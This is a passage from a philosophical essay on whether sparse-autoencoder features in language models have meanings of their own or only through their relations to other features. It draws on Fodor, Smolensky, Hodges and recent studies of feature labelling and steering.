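Grindrod instead treats features as further units of meaning alongside words, not as ingredients of them. On this account, the salt feature lies close to the word "salt" in the same network of similarities. The main difference between words and features is that a model stores a vector for every word in its vocabulary, whereas a feature is only implicit until somebody finds it. Features do seem to have sensible neighbours, which supports this account. For example, in a dictionary of features that Anthropic researchers made for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the feature for Helen Keller lies close to the one for Jane Goodall.

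What worries Grindrod is whether one can count features at all. A network needs separate nodes, but directions in a space have no gaps between them. If $a_1$ is the direction for Keller and $a_2$ the direction for Goodall, then

$$a(t) = (1-t)\,a_1 + t\,a_2$$

is another direction for every number $t$ between 0 and 1. If all of these counted as features, there would be infinitely many of them between any two.

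Grindrod answers that most of these directions don't mean anything, and that we shouldn't expect to find a further meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Keller and Goodall. The meaningful directions would then be separate points in a continuous space, perhaps with exceptions for matters of degree, such as how tall somebody must be to count as tall. This seems right for salt and air conditioning, but it relies on intuition. One could test it by looking at which texts activate the halfway directions. Another option is to count only the finitely many features in one particular dictionary. But a different dictionary could then give a different network of features, so a feature's meaning would depend on which autoencoder somebody happened to train.

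A more serious problem is that an orderly arrangement does not show where meaning comes from. We can use people's heights to work out who is close in height to whom, but nobody is 170 cm tall because of how tall other people are. Similarly, if every feature had a meaning of its own, we would still expect features with similar meanings to lie close together. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this point for words. "Salt" and "pepper" may occur in similar texts because of what they mean, in which case their neighbours are evidence of their meanings and not the source of them. They set this possibility aside to concentrate on other objections. So the geometry is compatible with both holism and the atomist view that holism is supposed to replace.

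### Coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree

An older argument for this view comes from a debate about connectionism, the proposal in the 1980s that the mind works like a neural network. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that thoughts have parts that recur from one thought to another, as words recur in sentences, and that connectionist networks had nothing like this. Smolensky (1988) replied that the networks did have parts, but that these parts change with their surroundings.

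His example came from Pylyshyn's suggestion in a debate that a network's representation of coffee could be found by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee. If each unit in the network stands for some small property of a scene, the units for an upright container with a handle are active in both cases, so they cancel. The remaining units stand for a hot liquid, a burnt odour, a brown liquid with a flat top, and a brown liquid touching porcelain.

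This is a representation of coffee, but of coffee in a cup. One could just as well have started with a can, a tree or a man, and computed

$$\text{coffee}_X = (X \text{ with coffee}) - (X \text{ without coffee}).$$

If $X$ is a can, the pattern for coffee might be burnt-smelling granules packed into a cylinder, and if $X$ is a tree, it might be brown beans hanging in the air. Smolensky thought these patterns have only a family resemblance, overlapping in various ways but sharing no core that is simply "coffee". In a written formula such as "with(cup, coffee)", the context is the surrounding symbols and the symbol "coffee" stays the same, whereas in Smolensky's network the context changes the internal structure of the symbol. Some units don't belong clearly to either the cup or the coffee, such as the one for brown liquid touching porcelain, which is present only because the two are together.

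Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argued that parts like these will not do what thought requires. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, and the natural explanation is that both thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their strict condition on such parts. One expression is a "Classical constituent" of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", which means that the part must be present whenever the whole is. They used this condition against another of Smolensky's schemes, in which a whole encodes its parts without containing them, and argued that parts that aren't present can't cause anything.

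The coffee pattern appears to fail the same condition. The representation of each container with coffee includes some coffee pattern, but no single pattern occurs in all of them. Smolensky could agree, since he never claimed that his constituents were like written symbols. So the condition counts against his theory of thought, but not against his claim that a network's pattern for coffee varies with the context.

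Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, disputes the claim itself. He thinks Smolensky gave the pattern the wrong content. If one unit means hot liquid and another means burnt odour, the two together should mean a hot liquid with a burnt odour wherever they occur. Subtracting the cup then leaves an unvarying representation of a hot, brown, burnt-smelling liquid touching porcelain. This isn't a representation of coffee, because it wouldn't respond to a cup of coffee beans. To represent coffee, a network would also have to treat the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, which a family resemblance between patterns doesn't guarantee.

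Lormand's reply is convincing as long as each unit has a fixed meaning, and Smolensky's own description of the example gives each unit one. A thoroughgoing holist would deny that even the units have fixed meanings, but then couldn't use the example to argue for holism, since it seems to work only if we know what the units stand for.

The dispute also applies to features, though none of these philosophers had sparse autoencoders in mind. A feature's direction is the same for every text, and only its strength varies. So if a language model did represent coffee in Smolensky's way, no single feature could capture how the representation changes with context. The autoencoder might learn several features, such as one for the hot drink and another for beans on the plant. Calling both "coffee" would then be too vague, and Lormand would advise writing more specific labels. Or it might learn one feature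 for whatever the patterns have in common, which could accurately be labelled "coffee", and use other features for the liquid, the porcelain and the leaves. Anything that fitted neither arrangement would end up in the reconstruction error, which no label describes.

### If every word depends on every other

The most familiar objection to holism, which Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed in the 1990s, is that it makes meaning unstable. If the meaning of each word depends on all the others, two speakers who differ over one word differ over every word, so no two people ever mean the same thing.

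In many versions of holism, what a person means by a word depends on everything that person believes, which has odd consequences. Suppose Ann thinks that dogs make good pets and Ben thinks they don't. On such a view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on meaning holism explains, they mean different things by "dog" and "pet", so there is no single claim they disagree about. Even learning that the Seattle Zoo has four elephants would change what somebody means by "elephant". If the same were true of features in a language model, a little extra training would change the meaning of every feature, and every label would be out of date.

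Holists usually answer that communication needs only similar meanings, not identical ones. It is enough that Ann and Ben agree on most things about dogs, such as that they are mammals and that they bark. Fodor and Lepore reply that this is circular. Ann and Ben share the belief that dogs are mammals only if they mean the same by "mammal", and holists deny that they do.

Word vectors give the holist a way to measure similarity without first assuming that people share beliefs. Grindrod and colleagues built such vectors from Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, a novel of about 522,000 words. For each word, they counted the other words within ten places on either side, then listed the words whose vectors were nearest to its own. They added Ernest Hemingway's "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", a story of just under 1,500 words, and made the lists again.

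"Know" occurs 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story. Its cosine with "understand" moved from 0.9523 to 0.9528, the other values shifted by similarly tiny amounts, and its nine nearest neighbours stayed the same, in the same order. Stein uses "glass" only twice, while Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café. Its closest neighbours changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". One would hope for this change, since the word had come to be used mainly for something to drink from.

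A larger test with Word2vec gave similar results. The researchers added an online encyclopedia of philosophy to about 143 million words of Wikipedia, enlarging the collection by 15%. The neighbours of "can" barely changed. "Atomism", which occurs nine times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the philosophy, gained "stoics", "metaphysics" and "common-sense" as close neighbours but kept seven of its original ten. Grindrod and colleagues warn that randomness in Word2vec might account for a few of these changes, and they give detailed lists for only four words. Still, the results make it plausible that adding text changes the neighbours of rare words while leaving those of common words much the same.

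A critic can ask how similar two meanings have to be before people understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that understanding comes in degrees. For example, someone who accepts an offer of peas and is served marrowfat peas has been slightly misunderstood.

The reply works, but it gives up some of the holism. If the meaning of "know" lies in its list of nearest neighbours, then adding Hemingway changed the meaning of "glass" but not that of "know". Holism as the encyclopedia defines it does not allow this, and what remains looks more like molecularism. Counting every distance, down to the fourth decimal place, would bring back full holism, but also the instability.

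The test is also harder to apply to features than to words because features have no spelling. Grindrod and colleagues could tell that "understand" was still next to "know" because the words were spelled the same in both models. Features in two dictionaries have only index numbers, and feature 560 in one has nothing to do with feature 560 in the other. Matching features by their labels would assume that the labels are right. Comparing the texts that activate them would avoid this assumption, but those texts are evidence about each feature separately, not about its neighbours.

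### What a holist should make of a label

Grindrod briefly criticises the practice of labelling. Researchers train an autoencoder to find a set number of directions, then have a language model label each one. He calls the result a "flat dictionary", from which one can learn little about how the features are related. He thinks this suggests atomism more than the composition of meanings from basic parts. He does not claim that isolated labels misdescribe features, and his criticism leaves open whether they do on a holist view.

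Strict holism would make every label false, or at least inexact, because no English phrase is related to other phrases exactly as a feature is related to other features. But it would do the same to every entry in a French–English dictionary, including the translation of "mouton", which also means mutton, as "sheep". That translation can still be good enough for a traveller, so an inexact label could be good enough for an engineer.

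The moderate holism that survives the instability objection implies that a label like "references to salt in various contexts" is a translation from the model's network of features into the network of English words. English readers understand the label because they already know how salt is related to pepper, to the sea and to sodium. The translation is good to the extent that the feature's neighbours match those of the English word. If the directions closest to feature 560 were for pepper, vinegar and sugar, the feature would seem to be about seasoning, whereas acids, chlorides and minerals would suggest chemistry. In either case the label would be true but incomplete, and a list of the nearest features would help to complete it. Making the list takes little compute, since it requires only the cosines between columns of the decoder matrix.

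This omission differs from the one Frege's principle would suggest. In "pass the salt", the word "salt" occurs with "pass" and "the", but its neighbours in a network of meanings are words like "pepper", which isn't in the sentence. Grindrod and colleagues also separate the two ideas. They note that deriving word meaning from sentences comes very close to Frege's principle, but say their own holism is about relations between words. The ideas are still connected, because a word vector's neighbours depend on the words that occur around that word across millions of sentences, not just one. For "growing", the neighbours of the "grow" feature might be features for rising and expanding. Adding "close to rising and expanding" to the label would answer the holist's objection without mentioning any of the three other features that were active on the word.

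## The case that each feature has its own meaning

On the atomist view, a feature's meaning depends on what reliably sets it off, not on the model's other features. If mentions of salt reliably set off feature 560, then the feature means salt, whether or not Gemma has another feature for pepper. Similarly, a smoke alarm's noise indicates smoke because smoke sets it off, and nobody has to know what the burglar alarm next to it is for.

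The American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended this view of words and thoughts for much of his career. He held that thinking is computation over mental representations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains, and asked what gives these representations their content. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe his answer as the view that content "consists of nothing more than causal or nomic relationships" between brain states and the world. A nomic relationship holds as a matter of law, so it covers new cases as well as past ones. If cats cause a certain brain state, and would continue to, that state means *cat*, and its meaning doesn't depend on anything about dogs.

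According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), Fodor also insisted that people's concepts must be identical, not just similar. A causal theory allows concepts to be identical. Ann and Ben both mean dogs by "dog" because dogs trigger the word in both of them, whatever they think of dogs as pets.

Fixed meanings are also easier to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "pet fish". People usually infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, but they can't infer this from "pet" or "fish" alone. So if a word's meaning were the set of inferences people draw from it, the meaning of the phrase would not follow from the meanings of its parts. A holist can reply that "weighs less than three ounces if it is a fish" is already part of what "pet" means. This answers the objection but makes the meaning of "pet" very complicated.

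### What atomism makes of a label

If Fodor's account holds for features, an isolated label is the right kind of description. Whether "References to salt in various contexts" is true of feature 560 depends only on whether salt is what activates it. Checking this requires only some texts and the feature's activity on them, which is roughly what automatic scoring uses. A list of the other active features would give no information about feature 560.

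This fits Grindrod's remark that a flat dictionary of labels suggests atomism. Deleting 24 of the 25 labels in his random sample from Gemma would not make the remaining one less true. But engineers may write labels one at a time only because it takes little effort, so their practice is not evidence that atomism is correct.

Wilks, in *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*, objects that an atomist dictionary is empty because it explains a word by pairing it with a symbol that is often just the same word in different type, so that "salt" means SALT. This is a fair complaint about a dictionary of English, but it has less force against feature labels. A direction in activation space has no English name before it is labelled, so it is informative to learn that column 560 of a matrix goes with salt.

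### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known evidence for the atomist comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, one of which is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

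They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. For every sentence, this feature was more active on average than any other. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. A Greek sentence and a photograph have almost nothing in common except the bridge, so it is natural to think the feature means the bridge.

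A feature could pass this test and still mean *bridge* or *famous landmark*. To rule this out, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active. The scale ran from 0 (no relevance to the bridge) to 3 (a clear match). The texts with the strongest activations all matched well. Those with weaker activations included texts about similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and tourist attractions elsewhere.

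*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that, by the researchers' own ratings, the median text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Its author compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues think very weak activations are not especially meaningful, and argue that the strongest ones have the most influence on what the model does. That may be so, but the label then describes the feature at its most active, not its usual behaviour. They also chose this feature, and three others they tested in the same way, because all four were easy to interpret.

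The researchers then tested the label by steering, which meant fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asking the model questions. Claude would ordinarily answer a question about its physical form by saying that it is an AI and has none. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, quote the steered reply, which begins "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and continues with praise for the bridge's orange colour and sweeping cables.

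A feature for errors in code gave more informative results, because the researchers steered it in both directions. It is active on division by zero and on a misspelt variable in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When they set it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message for a fault that wasn't there. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. They had based the label only on what activates the feature, so the label could easily have failed these tests.

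### Does steering usually do what the label predicts?

Grindrod calls steering somewhat artificial because it often needs a level of activity that the feature would never normally reach, and it can make the model produce nonsense. In a further study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Durmus and colleagues (2024) steered features connected with social bias. According to *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), they found unpredictable side effects, and the text became less coherent at extreme settings.

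Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger test. They sampled sets of 500 labels from published dictionaries for two Gemma models. For each label, they steered the model with the corresponding feature while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

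$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer that is full of salt but ignores the question therefore gets nothing. Simply prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, and sparse autoencoders did badly.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) thought that Wu and colleagues had often steered with the wrong features. They distinguished what activates a feature from what it makes the model write, and found that the two rarely match. One feature in an early layer of Gemma is active on the word "primary", but turning it up to high strength makes the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in a later layer makes the model write about hair, but its strongest activations are not on hair words, so a label based on the activating passages would probably leave out hair.

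Arad and colleagues then kept only features with a strong effect on the output and repeated the test on the larger Gemma model at two layers. The scores run from 0 to 2. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains only a small number of extra weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Features, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
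| Features, as tested by Arad and colleagues, unselected | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features selected for their effect on output | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores of Wu and colleagues. But compared with Arad and colleagues' own unselected features, choosing features by effect nearly doubled the score at layer 20 and raised it by about a fifth at layer 31.

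Better labels also help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. On several of the sites, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA. When judged only on whether the concept appeared in the answer, it came close to prompting. These results largely held when they skipped the step that selects features by effect, so a label chosen only from activations can predict what a feature does. However, they tested only a small selection of well-matched features, which is little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

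Even a good label may hold only over a certain range of steering strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma feature labelled as being about disclaimers, such as the model saying that it is an AI. When they turned the feature down, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, as one would expect. But the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, which the label gives no reason to expect, and the text remained as coherent as before. Such cases may be uncommon, since a search through 50 features of another model, Qwen3-1.7B, found no other clear one, though many of those features damaged the text at the relevant strengths.

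The same researchers found an effect that no one could have predicted from any single label. Three Qwen features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Suppressing all three together sometimes produced the layout of a recipe with meaningless codes where the ingredients should have been. This happened in 7 of 72 answers to a mixture of questions, and in none of 360 when the researchers suppressed other sets of three.

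Steering is therefore a fairly good test of a label when the feature was carefully chosen, but a poor one when it was picked at random. Its practical value is doubtful in both cases. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared current steering methods on two models, and none did better than prompting once side effects counted against them.

On Fodor's account, the steering failures may not be a problem for an atomist at all. What a feature means depends on what activates it, and steering shows only what happens afterwards. A smoke alarm still indicates smoke if everyone in the building ignores it. But an atomist who dismisses the failures for this reason can't then use the Golden Gate Bridge replies as evidence for the label, because those replies are also effects of steering.

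### Features as concepts

Beckmann and Queloz do take effects into account. They argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding, and that features provide the most basic kind, conceptual understanding. A model has conceptual understanding of a thing when it connects the many forms in which that thing can appear. Besides the bridge, they mention a feature for eyes that is active on descriptions in several languages, on the colon in ":)" and on code that draws an eye. In the second kind, a model connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. The third kind is a grasp of general principles.

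This order suits the atomist, since a model has its concepts before it connects them. But Beckmann and Queloz don't think being active on the right inputs is enough to make a feature a concept. Any system that predicts text well will contain something that correlates with the bridge. They also require the feature to help cause the model's behaviour towards the bridge, in a way that explains why that behaviour succeeds, which is why the steering results matter to them.

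This condition comes from theories on which a representation's content depends on its role in a larger system. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists such theories among the usual routes to holism. One can accept the condition without accepting holism, because a feature's role could depend on only a few other parts of the model. Still, someone who relies on steering to show what a feature means has already departed somewhat from Fodor's atomism.

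### Telling a mistake from a meaning

When steam from a shower sets off a smoke alarm, that is a false alarm. If the noise meant whatever sets it off, it would mean *smoke or steam*, and the alarm could never be false. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a problem that any theory of representation for neural networks has to face. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make the related point that something is a representation only if it can misrepresent.

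Suppose the bridge feature is weakly active on a text about Alcatraz. The activation could be a mistake, in which case the label is true. Or the feature could mean something broader, such as San Francisco landmarks with the bridge as the central case, and then the label is too narrow. The record of activations is the same in both cases.

Fodor's solution, published in 1987, is asymmetric dependence. *Meaning and Mental Representation* (2007), a set of reading notes, illustrates it with shrews that people mistake for mice. Shrews make people think "mouse" only because they look like mice, so they wouldn't have this effect if mice didn't. Mice would still have it if shrews didn't, so the thought is about mice. Applying this test to the bridge feature would require changing the model so that the bridge no longer activated the feature, then checking whether Alcatraz still did. The result might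 well depend on how one changed the model.

Another proposal is that a symbol means whatever triggers it under the best conditions. Researchers in effect apply this proposal when they name a feature after its strongest activations. The risk is that the name fits only extreme cases, as "the drowning liquid" would if it were the name for water. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that no proposal of either sort has convincingly excluded mistaken uses of a word from its meaning.

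Beckmann and Queloz describe two other ways to distinguish correct from mistaken uses of a concept, and think language models can plausibly satisfy either. On one, it is enough that other people can judge whether the concept has been applied correctly. The other is based on function. A smoke alarm was made to detect fires, so it is an error when steam sets it off. Nobody designed the bridge feature, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training selects a model's internal states for what they do, and so gives them functions. But training rewards only better predictions. If a little activity on texts about Alcatraz helped Claude predict the next word, training selected for that too, so it is not a mistake. This training also shaped Claude's weights, not the autoencoder's, so a feature has such a function only if the autoencoder has found a direction that Claude uses.

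Functions also depend on context. "Hearts pump blood" is a short description, but a heart couldn't have that function without blood vessels. An atomist who appeals to functions can therefore keep short labels, but can't claim that a feature would mean the same thing whatever else the model contained.

### What is left of "red"

Fodor's complaint about taking colour out of "red" is known as the residuum problem, and it is one of his arguments against definitions. Everything red is coloured, so it is tempting to treat *coloured* as part of the meaning of "red":

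$$\text{red} = \text{coloured} + r.$$

Here $r$ is whatever distinguishes red from the other colours. Anything $r$ applied to by itself would have to be red, and so would already be coloured. Then $r$ means *red*, and the other part of the definition adds nothing. Fodor concluded that words like "red" have no parts. He allowed that words such as "bachelor" and "vixen" have definitions, but thought they were rare.

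Grindrod shows that the problem is worse for anyone who wants to build word meanings out of features, because features come in degrees. If the vector for "king" contains a *royal* feature, one could halve its strength, but it is hard to say what being half royal would mean. Beckmann and Queloz's account of activation strength suggests an answer. For properties that don't come in degrees, they take strength to measure how far the text supports the property or draws attention to it. Half strength would then mean weaker evidence of royalty. This reading makes good sense of the feature, but it makes the vector for "king" a summary of evidence instead of a definition.

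The residuum problem supports atomism about words and counts against the view that word meanings are made out of features. But it is compatible with each feature having its own meaning, because a model could have one feature for red things and another for coloured things, each with its own causes, and neither would have to be part of the other.

### Features that make sense only inside a procedure

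Many interpretability researchers accept that models represent a lot of things as directions. Some doubt the stronger hypothesis that everything a model represents has its own direction, with a meaning a person could state in isolation. More examples like the Golden Gate Bridge feature would not establish that hypothesis.

One reason for doubt is that a system's behaviour can reflect a fact that no separate part of the system represents. A chess program may select a move after searching thousands of positions, with no component that represents the reason for the move. An atomist can accept this, since it shows only that a complete list of features would not fully describe the model.

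Counters are harder to deal with. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps count of the repetitions. The count has an exact function, but it need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output, and someone who collected the inputs on which it reached seven might find nothing in common. If a language model has a direction like this, automatic labelling will produce something vague or wrong. A defender of Fodor could say that the direction means *seven steps so far* because seven steps cause it. That may be true, but nobody could discover it without first understanding the procedure.

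Less exotic features could mislead in the same way. Suppose a feature marks plural nouns so that a later layer can produce "are" rather than "is", and it is most active in passages about crowds. The label "crowds" would fit those passages well but would not describe the feature's function.

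## The case that a label states what a feature contributes to the whole

If a feature marks plural nouns so that a later layer can produce "are", its meaning fits in a one-line label. A good one would be "makes 'are' more likely than 'is'". The label is about a single feature, but it describes that feature by what it contributes to the rest of the computation.

Some philosophers and logicians likewise hold that a word's meaning is the difference it makes to the sentences that contain it, even though dictionaries state that meaning by itself. Dummett's way of reconciling the context principle with compositionality comes close to this view. The view fits "every" especially well, because the meaning of "every" is a function that turns the meanings of other words into a claim. The logician Wilfrid Hodges (2006), in *Architectural questions about theories of sentence and word meanings*, reads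 Frege's rule as implying that most words have meanings of this kind.

Frege's text gives the view some support. In one passage that ties the meaning of words to sentences, he adds that "It suffices if the sentence as a whole has a meaning", because its parts then get their meanings too. Werning (2004) points out in *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation* that the literal reading of the principle neglects this remark.

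### From sentence meanings to word meanings

In 2001 Hodges proved that one can work out which words mean the same from the meanings of sentences alone. Kupffer (2008), in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?*, illustrates the method with a language of only four sentences, Pa, Pb, Qa and Qb. P and Q are predicates, and a and b are names. Each sentence means one of two pieces of fruit in a bowl, which is silly but keeps the example small:

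| | with a | with b |
|---|---|---|
| P | apple | apple |
| Q | pear | pear |

Swapping a and b never changes what a sentence means, so a and b are synonyms. Swapping P and Q changes the meaning from *apple* to *pear* or back, so P and Q are not synonyms. Putting a in place of P turns Pb into ab, which isn't a sentence, so a and P belong to different categories. A dictionary could give P the meaning *apple*, Q the meaning *pear*, and a and b some third meaning that they share. With the added rule that a sentence means whatever its predicate means, the dictionary gives the meanings of all four sentences.

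For the general case, call a sentence with a gap in it a frame, and write $G(e)$ for the result of putting the expression $e$ into the gap of frame $G$. Let $X$ be the set of sentences and $\mu(s)$ the meaning of sentence $s$. Then $e$ and $f$ are synonyms if, for every frame $G$,

$$G(e) \in X \iff G(f) \in X, \quad\text{and if both are in } X,\ \mu(G(e)) = \mu(G(f)).$$

The first of the theorem's three conditions is that every word occurs in some sentence. A word that occurs in none makes no difference to the meaning of any sentence, and *On the Compositional Extension Problem* (Westerståhl 2004) shows that all such words would be synonyms.

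The second condition, which goes back to the philosopher Edmund Husserl, is that synonyms share a category, so replacing a word with its synonym never makes a meaningful sentence meaningless. This isn't obviously true of English. "Likely" and "probable" seem to mean the same in "It is likely that Alex will leave", but nobody says "Alex is probable to leave". Werning thinks a defender of the condition can either deny that the two words are synonyms or say that the odd sentence is still meaningful.

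The third condition is that the sentence meanings are compositional. If two sentences count as synonyms, replacing one with the other inside a longer sentence, such as one that begins "Ann believes that", must leave the longer sentence's meaning unchanged. Otherwise the original meanings were too coarse, and Hodges's method would give the two sentences different meanings.

If a language meets these conditions, exactly one pattern of synonymy fits its sentences. To prove this, suppose two dictionaries both satisfy the definition, but only one treats "cup" and "mug" as synonyms. The other can separate them only if swapping them makes a difference in some sentence. But then the first dictionary does not satisfy the definition.

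Compositionality for words follows automatically. If "big" and "large" are synonyms, and so are "cup" and "mug", changing "big cup" to "large cup" and then to "large mug" does not affect the meaning of any sentence around it. So the contribution of the phrase depends only on the contributions of its words and the way they combine. Hodges calls the composition of meanings "a purely mathematical side-effect of the existence of syntax". His best-known example, in *A context principle* (2005), is Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for formal languages. Tarski mainly aimed to define truth for sentences, and his definition gave meanings to the smaller expressions by accident.

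All this makes the "all" version of the context principle exact. Nothing in it requires sentences to come first, as Werning notes.

### What the sentences leave open

The theorem settles which expressions mean the same, but not what they mean. Hodges's *Compositionality is not the problem* (1998) calls this gap the representation problem. Kupffer illustrates it by noting that once we know which words are synonyms, we could make their meanings other fruit from the bowl, or lice, as long as synonyms got the same one and we adjusted the rules of grammar to match.

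This matters for the most ambitious use of the theorem, Werning's argument against Quine. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language by watching when its speakers accept or reject a sentence. The linguist notices that they accept "Gavagai" when there is a rabbit nearby, and can match simple observation sentences like this one with English sentences. To go further, the linguist must split the sentences into words and guess a translation for each. Quine thought rival sets of guesses could fit everything the speakers did, so there would be no fact about which set was right.

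Werning replies that observation sentences have fixed meanings even on Quine's view, and that many words can occur in them. If the language meets Hodges's conditions, exactly one pattern of word meanings fits those sentences, so Quine's rival guesses can't all be right.

Kupffer objects that words may be synonyms in observation sentences but not in the rest of the language. If the toy language gains a predicate R, with Ra meaning the apple and Rb the pear, the four old sentences keep their meanings, but a and b are no longer synonyms. Kupffer also objects that a pattern of synonymy is much less than a translation. Werning doesn't dispute Quine's claim that "Gavagai" might be about rabbits or about undetached parts of rabbits. The result also depends on how one divides sentences into parts, which the two analyses of "María no fuma" did differently. Kupffer's case seems stronger. Given a grammar,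 the sentences show which words play the same role, and Quine could accept that.

A natural way to make the choice of meanings less arbitrary is to say that a word's meaning is just its contribution. A louse then can't be a meaning, because it isn't a contribution to anything. Kupffer suggests that contributions are "something like functions from linguistic contexts into sentence meanings". In the toy language, the meaning of P would be the function that yields the apple whether P is completed with a or with b.

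### Learning a word from its contexts

Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, connects this idea with neural networks. He starts from the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat's reading of Frege, on which the meaning of an expression is its *truth-value potential*:

$$M(\varphi) = M(\psi) \iff \forall x:\; T(x(\varphi)) = T(x(\psi)).$$

Here $x(\varphi)$ is the sentence formed by completing $\varphi$ with $x$, and $T$ is its truth value. This is close to Hodges's definition, with truth values as the sentence meanings. Unlike the truth value of one sentence, the truth values of all the sentences that contain "conquered" give a great deal of information about the word.

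Musil compares this definition with the training of Word2vec, which comes in two versions. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from a given word, while CBOW predicts a word from the words around it. As Musil describes it, each training step in Skip-gram keeps the vectors of the context fixed and adjusts the vector of the word. Going through the word's contexts one after another corresponds to "for all $x$" in Tugendhat's definition. CBOW does the reverse, which Musil sees as closer to atomism, and he suggests that this may be why it did worse in tests of meaning.

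The two versions differ less than this suggests, because in practice both adjust both sets of vectors during training. A bigger difficulty is that nobody tells the network which sentences are true. Musil answers that most sentences in the training text should be true, and that a network trained on sentences like "Cats can fly" would learn a poor vector for "cats". But even from entirely true text, the network learns which words are likely to occur together. "Hot" and "cold" occur in many of the same contexts, so their vectors tend to be close, even though swapping them makes many true sentences false.

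Musil presents the comparison as an analogy, and it works better if the whole is prediction rather than truth. A word vector summarises what a word contributes to predictions about text. A language model also outputs predictions, so prediction is the obvious whole for a feature to contribute to.

### The contribution of a feature

None of these writers discusses features inside a language model, and nobody seems to have applied Hodges's theorem to them. One way of doing so is to define a feature's contribution by ablation. Choose a number to read off from the model's output, such as the probability that the next word is "are", and call it $m(x)$ for a text $x$. Run the model again on the same text with feature $i$ set to zero, and call the new number $m_{-i}(x)$. The contribution of feature $i$ in that text is

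$$\Delta_i(x) = m(x) - m_{-i}(x).$$

Like Kupffer's contributions, $\Delta_i$ is a function of the context. An isolated label replaces this function with one value, or with a short rule such as "makes 'are' more likely", and is adequate if the replacement loses little.

In one case it loses nothing. Suppose the output were simply a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation $h$, so that $m = \langle w, h\rangle$ for some fixed list of weights $w$. Ablating feature $i$ subtracts its strength $c_i$ times its direction $d_i$ from $h$, so

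$$\Delta_i = \langle w, h\rangle - \langle w, h - c_i d_i\rangle = c_i\,\langle w, d_i\rangle .$$

In every text, the feature's contribution depends only on its own strength and the number $\langle w, d_i\rangle$. A feature in a network like this would fit the atomist's view. But the later layers of a language model do more than take weighted sums, and in those layers one feature can change the effect of another.

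Hodges's conditions have counterparts here too. Features that are never active contribute nothing, so they would all count as synonyms. As with Kupffer's predicate R, two features that make the same contribution in every text tested so far may contribute differently in the next one.

### "Good" and "not good"

Suppose that a model gives texts a score for positive sentiment, with one feature for "good" and another for "not". The numbers here are invented. "Good" adds 2 to the score in an ordinary context but takes away 1.5 when it comes under "not", and "not" has no effect without something to negate. Write $g$ and $n$ for the two features, each equal to 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The score is then

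$$m = 2g - 3.5\,gn .$$

If "good" comes under "not" in 10% of its contexts, its average contribution is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1.5) = 1.65 .$$

A label that gave this average would be wrong by 0.35 in plain contexts and by 3.15 in negated ones, where it would also have the wrong sign. The label "adds 2" would be exactly right 90% of the time and wrong by 3.5 otherwise. Because the two true values are 3.5 apart, any single number must be wrong by at least 1.75 in at least one kind of context.

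The average also depends on which texts one collects. In a set of 100 complaints that contain "good", where "not" negates the word in half of them, the label of 1.65 predicts that "good" adds 165 points in total, but the true figure is 25. The model has not changed, and the label was an accurate average for the texts it came from.

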